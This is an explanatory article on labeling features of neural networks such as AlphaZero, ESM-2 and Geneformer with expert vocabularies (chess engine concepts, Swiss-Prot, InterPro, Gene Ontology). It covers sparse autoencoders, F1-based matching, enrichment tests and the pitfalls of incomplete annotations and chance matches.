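# Expert vocabularies as labels for neural network features: chess concepts, protein databases and materials properties

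## What does it mean to label a network's features with an expert vocabulary?

A neural network that learns from examples to play chess or model protein sequences may come to represent concepts such as passed pawns or binding sites because they help with the task, even though nobody programmed them in. To find out whether it does, researchers often use lists of concepts that experts already keep, such as the terms chess programs use to evaluate a position, the entries in protein databases, and the functions biologists assign to genes. Labeling a network's features with an expert vocabulary means breaking the network's internal activity into units, comparing where each unit is active with where each concept applies, and giving the unit the concept's name if the two match closely enough.

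Here, an expert vocabulary is a set of concepts that a specialist field defined in advance, together with a way to tell where each one applies. Each concept is called a term, such as "bishop pair" in chess or "zinc finger" in protein biology. An annotation is a record that a term applies to a particular input, such as amino acids 40 to 62 of one protein. Expert vocabularies include formal ontologies, which also specify fixed relations between their terms, and the scoring functions inside a chess engine.

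Much of the work concerns a few models. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess entirely by playing itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose it for *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* because any human concepts found in it could not have come from human games. ESM-2 is a protein language model, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids in a sequence. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) matched its features with a protein database. Geneformer learned from the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Kendiukhov (2026) compared its features with several databases of gene function in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*.

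Researchers can also name a feature by having a person or a language model write a description based on the inputs that activate it most. Simon and Zou did this too, but they note that judgements of whether a feature is interpretable remain subjective. Using a vocabulary that existed before anyone examined the network removes some of this subjectivity, because nobody could have worded its terms to suit the features.

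Expert labels turn thousands of anonymous numbers into a list that a chess player or a biologist can read and dispute. This appeals to auditors, the people or bodies that check what a model has learned and how it may fail. Simon and Zou hope that such lists will expose spurious correlations and biologically implausible features, and help to distinguish a model that has learned physical and chemical principles from one that has memorised motifs. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) points to the prediction of disease variants and to protein design, where users have to judge how far to trust an output. McGrath and colleagues warn that if a strong network's representations do not resemble human concepts at all, an explanation of its decisions in human terms may be no more than a rationalisation. They also concede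 that their method measures correlation between concept and representation, not causation, so a label can at best start an audit.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network transforms its input in steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, and a neuron is one place in that list. In the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, each of the six layers produces 320 numbers for every amino acid in the protein. In AlphaZero's network, each of the twenty main layers produces 16,384 numbers for a chess position, or 256 for each of the 64 squares.

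Labeling each neuron by what it responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. When a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, it can store each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons, and use the same neurons in many patterns.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts set the neurons' values to (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its value alone does not always identify the concept, but the two values together do, provided that only one concept is present at a time. Real networks can represent many more concepts because they have more dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but a space of several hundred dimensions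 has a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and they interfere little as long as each input involves only a few of them.

A feature is a direction in the network's activations that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. A neuron is the special case where that direction runs along a single coordinate.

Simon and Zou found that single neurons in any one layer of ESM-2 clearly matched at most 15 of the biological concepts they tried, while directions extracted from the same activations matched up to 143. They read this as strong evidence of superposition. The comparison somewhat favors the directions, because there were 32 times as many of them as neurons and so 32 times as many chances of a match. But when they repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, they found none of these concepts.

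Kendiukhov's measurements on Geneformer fit the geometric picture. Each layer has 4,608 extracted directions in a space of 1,152 dimensions, and the average cosine between two of them (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction, ignoring sign) is between 0.033 and 0.040, or an angle of about 88 degrees. Kendiukhov concludes that the model represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions. But that figure is a count of directions added up over eighteen separate layers, and Kendiukhov fixed the number per layer beforehand. Labelling is supposed to establish how many of these directions are biological concepts, and only about half of them matched any database term.

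### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The directions do not come with the network, so researchers need a way to extract them. The common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network whose only job is to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In Simon and Zou's notation,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{dict}}} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

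Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, which for ESM-2 is a list of 320 numbers for one amino acid. The dictionary contains $d_{\text{dict}}$ features, here 10,240. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, also a list of 320 numbers, and is the same for every input. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$ at this amino acid. It depends on the input and is zero for most features. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ is a baseline that the autoencoder always adds. If only features 17 and 4,002 are active, with strengths 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is $\mathbf{b} + 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_{17} + 0.3\,\mathbf{d}_{4002}$.

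The strengths come from an encoder. Setlur and colleagues write it as $f(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E)$: multiply the activation by a matrix $E$, add a constant, and replace every negative result with zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so as to make the following quantity small, where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

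The left-hand term penalises reconstruction errors. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of all the features, which penalises using many at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty relative to the first. Without the second penalty, 10,240 directions could reproduce the 320 numbers in infinitely many ways, with no basis for choosing among them. Kendiukhov used a variant that enforces sparsity directly by keeping the 32 strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

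The training uses no expert labels, but Simon and Zou used the vocabulary directly afterwards to choose among autoencoders. For each layer, they trained twenty with different settings and kept the one whose best features agreed most closely with the database concepts. This is sensible if the aim is readable features, but it means the dictionary had already been selected for agreement with those concepts before anyone counted the matches.

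The equation is also only approximate. Kendiukhov's dictionaries for Geneformer accounted for 77% to 85% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. Labelling the features cannot describe any information in the remaining 15% to 23%, because no feature captures it.

### Starting from a term, or starting from a feature

Someone who has a vocabulary and a network can begin at either end. McGrath and colleagues began with the terms. They took positions from a large archive of human games, computed the value of a concept such as "mobility" for each position, and recorded AlphaZero's activations on the same positions. Then they trained a probe, a simple model that predicts the term from the activations. Theirs was a weighted sum,

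$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{z} + b$$

in which $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation of one layer, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight per neuron and $b$ is a constant; for yes-or-no concepts they squeezed the result into the range between 0 and 1. For graded concepts they fitted the weights on 100,000 positions and tested the probe on 30,000 others. Accurate predictions on unseen positions mean that the layer carries information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can read off. Because the procedure is automatic, they could repeat it for every concept, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, and plot when and where each concept appeared.

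A probe tests only for concepts the researcher chose beforehand. It may show that mobility is readable at layer 10 without showing what else layer 10 contains. Simon and Zou therefore began with the features. They ran ESM-2 on tens of thousands of proteins, recorded which amino acids activated each feature, and searched 433 database concepts for one that applied in the same places. Kendiukhov did something similar for whole genes, taking the 20 genes on which a feature was most active and testing whether any database term appeared among them more often than expected by chance. Both methods need a rule for how much agreement is enough to assign a label. Earlier work on image networks took a similar approach. "Network dissection" matched single units with labelled pictures, and researchers found neurons that responded to mountain tops or snow.

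Probing and searching from the features give different totals, which are easy to confuse. Probing measures the fraction of the vocabulary that the network represents. Searching from the features can also measure this, as concept coverage (the fraction of terms with at least one matching feature), but it also gives the labelled share, the fraction of the dictionary's features that match some term. A network could represent every term of a short vocabulary and still have thousands of features that match no term, which only a search from the features would reveal.

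### The vocabularies and who assigns their terms

In chess, the clearest case, McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. "Bishop pair" returns 1 if the side to play has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or graded scores. Many of their concepts come from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation consists of separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and so on. Stockfish computes most of these for White and for Black, and the total is White's score minus Black's. The researchers added 116 functions of their own for more specific concepts such as forks, pins, contested files and details of pawn structure. All of these functions run quickly on any legal position and give the same answer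 every time. But a program's "king safety" is a simplified version of what a grandmaster means by the term.

Proteins have no such program. Their main reference is the UniProt Knowledgebase, which Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe as two collections. In Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part, expert curators add and evaluate experimental and computational information for each entry. In TrEMBL, the unreviewed part, automated systems annotate the entries. Swiss-Prot dates from July 1986, according to *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* describes how its curators read publications in full, reconcile conflicting results and write up what is known about each protein. Many of their annotations apply to particular places in the chain, such as an amino acid that binds a metal ion or a stretch that forms a zinc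 finger (a small fold that holds a zinc ion). These local labels suit a feature that is active at only some positions in the sequence. But curation is slow, and Swiss-Prot holds about 572,000 sequences, compared with about 245 million in TrEMBL.

A study rarely uses the whole of an expert vocabulary. Simon and Zou sampled 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, split them in half, and kept a concept only if one half contained more than 10 separate regions or more than 1,500 amino acids with that label. This filter left 433 concepts and excluded rare terms, so no feature could be matched to those terms.

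InterPro covers far more proteins because software assigns its labels. It combines twelve member databases (Blum, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024, *InterPro*), including Pfam, a collection of protein families, and CATH-Gene3D, which classifies domains (sections of a protein that form units of their own) by their structure. Each member database supplies signatures, which are statistical models or text patterns used to recognise the members of a family or the presence of a domain. InterPro's curators check the signatures for false matches, merge those that describe the same thing and arrange related entries in a hierarchy. For example, four databases each had a signature for the CUB domain, and InterPro has one entry for it. Version 101.0 had integrated 96% of Pfam's signatures but only 43% of CATH-Gene3D's. That version had 45,899 entries, and 96.8% of Swiss-Prot sequences and 81.8% of those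 in UniProt as a whole had at least one match. Between versions 99.0 and 101.0, InterPro also added 3,887 entries with names and descriptions written by a language model, which the website marks as AI-generated, so the vocabulary is no longer fully independent of neural networks.

The Gene Ontology labels whole gene products, usually proteins. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms in three branches, which cover what a gene product does at the molecular level, where in the cell it does it, and which larger biological process it serves. Relations link the terms. For example, "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" *is a* "transcription regulator activity", so a gene product with the narrower term also falls under the broader one. A network feature may fit a broader term better than any of the narrower terms under it. Each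 annotation links one gene product to one term and records the evidence, which may be a direct experiment or indirect evidence such as the known function of a related gene.

The ontology also changes over time. In about three years, its editors added 768 terms and retired 4,173, including "DNA methylation on cytosine", which duplicated a term in another branch. A feature labelled in 2022 may carry a term that has since been retired. Aleksander and colleagues ask anyone who publishes an analysis to cite the release they used.

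Materials science often uses numerical labels instead of the named concepts used in biology. These labels are properties of a compound, such as its band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current), its stiffness, or the energy released or absorbed when it forms. Researchers measure these properties in a laboratory or calculate them with quantum-mechanical simulations. They then test whether a feature grows stronger as the property increases, rather than whether it occurs in the same places as a named concept.

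| Vocabulary | What carries the label | Who or what assigns it | Grain | What a missing label means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess concepts | A board position | A program | The whole position; yes/no, a count or a score | "No", by the program's definition |
| Swiss-Prot | Parts of a protein, or the whole of it | Curators, from publications and checked predictions | From one amino acid to a domain of several hundred | Not known |
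| InterPro | A protein sequence or a stretch of it | Software, with signatures that curators have checked | Site, domain or family | No signature matched; for the protein itself, not known |
| Gene Ontology | A gene product | Curators and computational pipelines, with evidence on record | The whole gene product; terms run from broad to narrow | Not known |
| Materials properties | A compound or crystal structure | Measurement or simulation | Usually one number per material | Nobody has measured or calculated it |

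### When a missing label means "no" and when it means "not known"

Database designers describe the difference in the last column as one between the closed-world and open-world assumptions. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if one cannot conclude that it is true. The open-world assumption, according to *Semantic Annotation of Mutable Data*, does not allow that inference.

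Chess concepts form a closed world because a function can compute each one for any position, so no position is left unlabelled. Suppose a researcher believes a feature stands for the bishop pair, but it is strongly active in a position where the side to play has one bishop. The function returns 0, meaning there is no bishop pair, so the feature is wrong by that definition. If this happens often, the researcher should drop the label. People can still disagree about subtler terms, because another programmer might define king safety differently.

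Simon and Zou found a feature of ESM-2 that is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. Every protein that activated the feature strongly had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, except one. A mechanical comparison would count that protein as a false positive. But the sequence around the active position closely resembled the labelled motifs, and InterPro listed a Nudix motif for the same protein. The InterPro entry shows only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, not that it is at this exact position, so the evidence is not conclusive. Most likely, though, the feature correctly detected the motif and the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete.

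Gaps like these are normal in biological databases. Bateman and colleagues report that about 17% of the curated proteins have annotated metal-binding sites, compared with 3% of the unreviewed ones, and they treat the difference as room for new predictions. Aleksander and colleagues found that 84% of human protein-coding genes have at least one reviewed Gene Ontology annotation, but only 47% have one in all three branches. A gene product can have several functions, so an entry with some labels may still lack others. *Phylogenetic Profiling* therefore warns that a missing annotation is not evidence that the function is absent. Some annotations are missing because UniProt's curators select representative papers and concentrate on widely studied species, as *eGenPub, a text mining system for extending computationally mapped bibliography* explains.

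Scripts that compare features with protein annotations usually turn each annotation into ones and zeros, amino acid by amino acid, and count a blank as a zero, even though a blank may only mean that nobody has recorded a site there. If a feature is active at 100 places and 70 of them carry the matching label, the script scores the feature as right 70% of the time. But if 20 of the other 30 places are real sites that nobody has recorded, the true figure is 90%. The error can also make a feature look better than it is, because a feature that finds every labelled site may miss many unlabelled ones, and no script can count those.

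It would be just as wrong to treat every unexplained activation as a discovery, since then no evidence could count against a label. UniProt invited machine-learning groups to predict metal-binding sites across its whole knowledgebase, and Bateman and colleagues report that all the submissions contained many false positives. A disagreement between a protein feature and a database needs to be checked against another database or in the laboratory before it counts as evidence for or against either.

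InterPro's software searches every sequence, so a missing label means that none of its signatures matched. The protein may still belong to a family that nobody has modelled yet. The Gene Ontology lets curators record that something is unknown. *Missing Links Between Gene Function and Physiology in Genomics* describes how curators who find that one aspect of a gene is uncharacterised annotate the gene to the top term of that branch. In the molecular function branch, for example, this means that the gene has some molecular function, but nobody knows which. A matching script that looks only at the more specific terms discards that information and enters a zero.

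## How is a feature matched to a term?

A protein annotation is yes or no for each amino acid, but a feature's strength is a number on a scale that differs between features, so a script has to convert it to yes or no before counting agreements. Simon and Zou developed a way to do this for ESM-2, and Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, reused it on a version of the model with 3 billion parameters. Models of gene activity need another method because the databases attach their terms to whole genes, so Kendiukhov used gene-set enrichment, a statistical test on lists of genes. The two methods set very different standards for a label, so the number of labelled features depends heavily on the method used.

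### From activation strength to an F1 score

Simon and Zou first ran their 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins through ESM-2 and recorded each feature's highest activation. They divided the feature's activations by that maximum and multiplied its direction by the same number, which leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction unchanged. Every feature then runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means half the strongest activation in the sample. The scale therefore depends on one extreme value. If a single protein activates a feature twice as strongly as any other protein does, the feature's activations on the other proteins are all 0.5 or below.

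They then treated a feature as "on" wherever its scaled strength passed a threshold, and tried five thresholds: 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. At 0, any activity at all counts. For each feature, term and threshold, they counted the true positives (amino acids where the feature is on and the term applies) and the false positives (amino acids where the feature is on and the term is not recorded). From these they calculated

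$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{hit}}}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the precision and $R$ the recall, while $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives. $D_{\text{all}}$ is the number of domains, which here means all the separate regions annotated with the term, and $D_{\text{hit}}$ is the number of those in which the feature is on at least once. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. For a feature with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.51 but the F1 score is 0.04.

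Here is how the thresholds might work out for an invented feature and a term with 100 annotated regions:

| Threshold | Amino acids where the feature is on | Of these, inside the term | Precision | Regions hit | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 500 | 270 | 0.54 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 220 | 200 | 0.91 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 152 | 0.95 | 76 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
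| 0.8 | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

A higher threshold removes false positives but misses more regions. Simon and Zou keep the threshold with the best F1. Here that threshold is 0.5, and it gives the feature a score of 0.90 for this term. The score describes only activations above that threshold. The feature is also weakly active at hundreds of places where the term does not apply, as the first row shows, so weak activation in a new protein does not mean the term applies there.

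A feature and a term must have an F1 score above 0.5 to count as a match, so a feature with perfect recall needs a precision of only just over one third. Simon and Zou describe three features that all match the term for the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped structure in the outer membrane of some bacteria. One has an F1 of 0.998 and is active on almost nothing else. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, are active on many kinds of beta barrel, and Simon and Zou report that they have high recall but lower precision. If the feature scoring 0.611 has perfect recall, its precision is about 0.44, so more than half of the amino acids that activate it lie outside the structure in its label. "Beta barrel" would be a better name for it, but a list of labels without scores would not show how it differs from the first feature.

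Some pairs may also pass by chance, because with 10,240 features, 433 terms and five thresholds, the procedure computes about 22 million F1 scores for each layer. To guard against this, Simon and Zou looked for pairs that scored above 0.5 in one half of their proteins, the validation set, and counted a pair only if it scored above 0.5 again in the held-out half. The second test also offers some protection against bias from choosing the autoencoders for their agreement with Swiss-Prot, because they made that choice using only a fifth of the validation set.

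The second test removes matches that depended on a few unusual proteins. It is less useful for showing that a feature would find the term in an unfamiliar protein family, because Simon and Zou describe splitting a random sample in half and mention no step to keep related proteins together, so close relatives can fall on both sides. The test also doesn't catch matches that repeat for a trivial reason. Detecting those requires a comparison with a network that has learned nothing.

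### Counting recall by domain

The recall formula is unusual. Recall would normally be the fraction of all the term's amino acids where the feature is on. Simon and Zou explain the change with a feature, number 7653, that is active at two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. There were 45 of these enzymes in the held-out proteins. The feature's precision was 1.0, since it was on only where the term applied. But a tyrosine recombinase domain is hundreds of amino acids long and the feature marks two of them, so its recall per amino acid was 0.011. That gives

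$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{1.0 \times 0.011}{1.0 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

By this count the feature is a very poor match, even though it identifies all 45 enzymes with no false positives. If recall is counted by domain instead, the feature finds 45 out of 45, so recall and F1 both rise to 1.0.

The change accounts for features that cover much less of a protein than their labels do. Curators label every amino acid from the start of a domain to its end, but a feature may respond to only one helix or one conserved amino acid within it. Recall per amino acid would give the narrowest features the lowest scores, however reliable they were.

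But the new formula gives a feature full credit for finding a domain of 300 amino acids whether it is active on one of them or all 300. The score therefore cannot distinguish a feature for the whole domain from a feature for something small that always sits inside it. Simon and Zou found a group of features associated with protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. One was active on a helix and a sheet just before the loop where the reaction takes place, and others were active on different regions near that loop. The label "protein kinase domain" is correct for each of these features, but it leaves out how they differ. If researchers reported both kinds of recall, readers could see how much of the domain each feature marks. For feature 7653, the two values are 1.0 and 0.011.

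Recall by domain also favors long terms over short ones. Suppose a feature is on at random at one amino acid in 50. It will be on at least once in a stretch of 300 amino acids 99.8% of the time, but in a motif of five only about 10% of the time. Recall is thus nearly automatic for long domains, and only precision can rule out bad matches. Precision is usually enough, because a random feature's precision is the fraction of all amino acids that the term covers, which is tiny for most domains. But if a term covered more than a third of all amino acids, even a feature that was on everywhere would pass.

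This may partly explain why Parsan and colleagues found a match for about 76% of the domain terms they tried but at most 16% of the motif terms. Motifs could also be harder for the model to represent, or the autoencoder could fail to separate them from their surroundings. The scores do not show which explanation matters most.

### What a gap in the database does to the score

Gaps in the annotations also distort the F1 score, because a script counts a missing annotation as a "no". Suppose a term applies to single amino acids, so recall is the same whether it counts amino acids or regions. A feature is on at 100 sites, the term applies at all of them, and curators have recorded 80. The feature is on at all 80 recorded sites, so its measured recall is 1.0, but its measured precision is 80 / 100 = 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89. With a complete database, all three numbers would be 1.0.

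The measured F1 can also be too high. If there are another 50 real sites that nobody has recorded and that the feature misses, the script cannot count them, so the measured F1 is still 0.89. But the feature has found only 100 of the 150 real sites, so its true recall is 0.67 and its true F1 is 0.80. If the recorded annotations are correct, measured precision is a lower limit on true precision, but measured F1 can be higher or lower than true F1.

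Errors of this size rarely affect whether a feature gets a label, because 0.80 and 0.89 are both well above 0.5, but larger gaps in the annotations do. If curators have recorded only 30% of the sites for a term, a feature that finds every real site and nothing else has a measured precision of 0.30, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.46, so it gets no label. A reader would conclude that the network has no feature for the concept, when it has a perfect one. This is most likely with terms that few people have studied, which are also the terms where a reliable feature would be most useful to biologists.

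A researcher can check some of these cases without a laboratory. Scientists who reviewed the InterPLM preprint on PREreview asked why one protein that strongly activated the Nudix feature had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. They also asked whether TrEMBL already had an automatic label for it, and whether BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, would find relatives with the label. If TrEMBL has the label or BLAST finds such relatives, the apparent false positive is probably a label missing from Swiss-Prot. The feature would then also be less valuable as an annotation tool, because an older and simpler program could have supplied the label. The reviewers thought this was likely for many of the sequences that the features could annotate.

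### Testing a list of genes for enrichment

Geneformer reads a cell as a list of active genes and produces an activation for each gene. Kendiukhov ran 2,000 human cells through the model, averaged each feature's activation on each gene, and kept the top 20 genes for each feature. For example, one feature in the first layer had CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, genes that cells use when they divide, near the top of its list. Kendiukhov then compared each list with five databases: the biological-process branch of the Gene Ontology; the pathway collections KEGG and Reactome; STRING, which records interactions between proteins; and TRRUST, which records which genes regulate which others.

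A list of 20 genes will share a few members with many terms by accident. Biologists have long dealt with this by gene-set enrichment, which compares the overlap with the overlap one would expect from a random list. Kendiukhov used the common version, a one-sided Fisher's exact test. Suppose the background, meaning all the genes that could have been on the list, contains $N$ genes, of which $K$ belong to the term. If someone draws $n$ genes at random, the probability that at least $k$ of them belong to the term is

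$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to draw exactly $i$ genes from the term and the rest from outside it, and the denominator is the number of ways to draw any $n$ genes. A small $p$ means a random list would rarely overlap the term this much.

In an invented example, three of a feature's top 20 genes belong to a term with 200 genes. If the background is 20,000 genes, roughly the whole human set of protein-coding genes, 1% of them belong to the term. A random list of 20 would contain 0.2 of the term's genes on average, and $p$ is about 0.001. But if the background is only the 2,000 genes that the cells express, and 100 of these belong to the term, the share rises to 5%. A random list would then contain 1.0 of the term's genes on average, and $p$ is about 0.07. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the feature matches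 the term only against the first background.

The second background, the expressed genes, is the right one here because a gene that none of the cells express never appears in the model's input and so could not have reached the top 20 for any feature. In the example, 5% of the expressed genes are annotated with the term, against 1% of the genome. Any list of expressed genes would therefore look enriched against the whole genome, whichever feature it came from, and the enrichment would reflect which genes the cells express rather than what the feature responds to.

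The choice of background has large effects in ordinary biology. According to *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, a major database lists about 78,000 human genes, but a single tissue typically expresses only 12,000 to 20,000 of them at levels that sequencing can detect. In its example analysis, using detected genes as the background gave 207 significant pathways, and using all annotated genes added 601 false ones. It also notes that researchers disagree about how serious the problem usually is. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* warns that many tools use the whole genome by default, and asks researchers to always report their background.

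Kendiukhov reports the test, the correction and the databases, but not the background set of genes. The cells in the study had an average of 2,028 active genes each. Different cells express different genes, so more genes than this could have reached a top-20 list, but probably far fewer than the whole genome. If the test used the whole genome as its background, some of the labels on Geneformer's features probably reflect which genes the cells express. Rerunning the test with only the genes that occur in the data would show whether they do.

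A strong match should hold up when the test is rerun with a different background or different gene sets. *A gene set collection of human RBP target genes* tested a list of genes that the protein PUM2 binds, using three combinations of background and gene sets, and the known PUM2 set ranked first each time. This is limited evidence, because one of the changes only cut the background from 14,411 genes to 13,892, and the overlap was large, at close to 200 genes. With lists of 20 genes, a match can depend on three or four of them, and the background matters much more.

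Genes with no annotation can be kept in the background and counted as outside the term, or dropped because nobody knows whether they belong. ClusterProfiler, a widely used program, drops them. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* treats this as an error and works around it by adding a gene set that contains the entire background, which forces the program to keep every gene. The choice makes little difference if the feature's top genes are as well annotated as the rest. If they are better annotated, dropping the unannotated genes removes a larger share of the background than of the top genes, and the same overlap looks less surprising. Keeping them raises the open-world problem again, because counting an unannotated gene as a non-member assumes that a missing annotation means the gene doesn't belong.

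Finally, a feature gets tested against many terms, and at a cut-off of 0.05 about one unrelated term in 20 could pass. Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false matches to an average of at most 5% of the accepted ones. It sorts the $p$-values of all $m$ tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank $r$, that satisfies

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m} \times 0.05$$

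Every term up to that rank counts as a match. With 1,000 terms, a single good match needs a $p$ of 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005 or less. The invented overlap of three genes, with $p$ at about 0.001, fails this even against the larger background of 20,000 genes, unless around 20 terms have a $p$ that low or lower. A fourth gene would bring $p$ down to about 0.00004, and the term would pass on its own. Against the 2,000 expressed genes, an overlap of four would give a $p$ of about 0.015, which is too high for the term to pass on its own.

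### Two different standards for a label

An F1 score measures how closely a feature and a term coincide, while an enrichment test measures how confident one can be that their overlap is larger than a random list would produce. A feature can pass an enrichment test with only 3 of its top 20 genes in a 200-gene term. Under the F1 rule, its precision would be 3 / 20 = 0.15, its recall 3 / 200 = 0.015, and its F1 about 0.03.

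Enrichment is lenient for good reasons. It uses only the top of a feature's list, which cannot be expected to contain a whole pathway of 200 genes, and a feature may well represent part of a process that no database lists separately. But the resulting label is looser. Kendiukhov counted 336,067 matches between features and terms in Geneformer, spread over 43,241 labelled features, or nearly eight terms per labelled feature. Many of these are probably different names for the same process, because the pathway databases overlap. The feature with the cell-division genes, for example, had matches in four of the five databases. Still, this method typically produces a set of candidate descriptions, and someone has to choose among them to name the feature.

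### Labelled share and concept coverage

Once researchers have a matching rule, they can calculate the labelled share (the fraction of features that match at least one term) and the concept coverage (the fraction of terms that match at least one feature). Either can change while the other stays the same.

In a hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 features, 200 match terms from a vocabulary of 100, and together they cover 40 of those terms. The labelled share is 20% and the concept coverage is 40%. A second autoencoder of the same size, trained on the same network, has 400 matching features, but the extra ones are all narrower versions of features in the first dictionary, such as separate features for different parts of a kinase. They match the same 40 terms, so the labelled share doubles to 40% while concept coverage stays at 40%. A third autoencoder might have only 200 matching features that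 cover 70 terms, giving a labelled share of 20% and concept coverage of 70%.

Parsan and colleagues found that one sparse autoencoder can have more matching pairs of a feature and a term than another without covering more terms. They trained two kinds on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, each with 20,480 features. One kind keeps only the strongest features. The other, called a Matryoshka autoencoder, sorts its features into nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation using only the features in that group. Both covered 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot terms (48.9%), but the Matryoshka autoencoder had 2,677 matching pairs and the other had 2,461. On the 8-million-parameter model, the Matryoshka autoencoder had 287 pairs and covered 72 terms, while the other had nearly three times as many pairs (844) but covered only about a third more terms (95).

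These are counts of feature-term pairs, so a feature that matches two terms is counted twice. Swiss-Prot terms can nest, so one feature may match both "RING-type zinc finger" and "zinc finger". With 2,677 pairs, at most 13% of the features in that dictionary have a label.

Each measure also depends on which terms the researcher includes. Simon and Zou's scoring left out several kinds of Swiss-Prot annotation, including those for membrane-crossing and DNA-binding stretches of a protein. A feature that perfectly marked membrane-crossing stretches might therefore count as unlabelled, although Swiss-Prot annotates them. The effect on concept coverage depends on which terms the researcher leaves out. Excluding rare terms that no feature matches raises coverage without any change to the network.

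Kendiukhov labelled a feature if it matched any term in any of five databases, so adding a sixth database would raise the share of labelled features or leave it roughly unchanged. By that rule, 52.4% of Geneformer's features had a label, compared with 31.0% for scGPT, a similar model trained on 33 million cells. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT may spread information more evenly over its features because it takes in exact expression levels, while Geneformer takes in only the order of the genes. But the two models' features also came from different cells. Geneformer's came from a single laboratory cell line, and scGPT's came from immune, kidney and lung cells, with no more than 1,200 genes per cell. Different genes could therefore reach the top 20 for each model, which alone could account for part of the gap.

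## How can a real match be told from a chance one?

Simon and Zou's search makes about 22 million comparisons in each layer of ESM-2, enough for some features to score well by luck. If each unrelated pair of a feature and a term had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the F1 cut-off on a given set of proteins, about 4,400 unrelated pairs would pass, out of about 4.4 million pairs in total.

Other matches are not due to chance but are still not evidence of what the network learned. The input to a protein model already gives the amino acid at each position, so a feature that is active on every glycine may only be passing on its input, and it will match "glycine" on new proteins too. Detecting such matches requires an untrained baseline, which is the same matching procedure run on a network or dictionary that has learned nothing.

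### Testing for luck

A second test on held-out proteins removes most of the chance matches. If each of the 4,400 pairs has a one in 1,000 chance of passing again, about four will remain. More will remain if some held-out proteins are closely related to proteins in the first set.

A permutation test estimates what F1 score a feature could get by chance. The researcher leaves the feature's activations as they are, gives each protein's annotations to a different protein of similar length, and recalculates the F1 score. Any agreement that remains is accidental. If the true score is higher than all of 1,000 reshuffled scores, the *p*-value is about 0.001.

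Reshuffling single amino acids lets too many chance matches pass, though it is easier than reshuffling whole stretches. Features and annotations both tend to come in unbroken stretches, which can overlap a lot by accident. Scattered single positions rarely overlap that much, so reshuffling them makes accidental overlap look rarer than it is.

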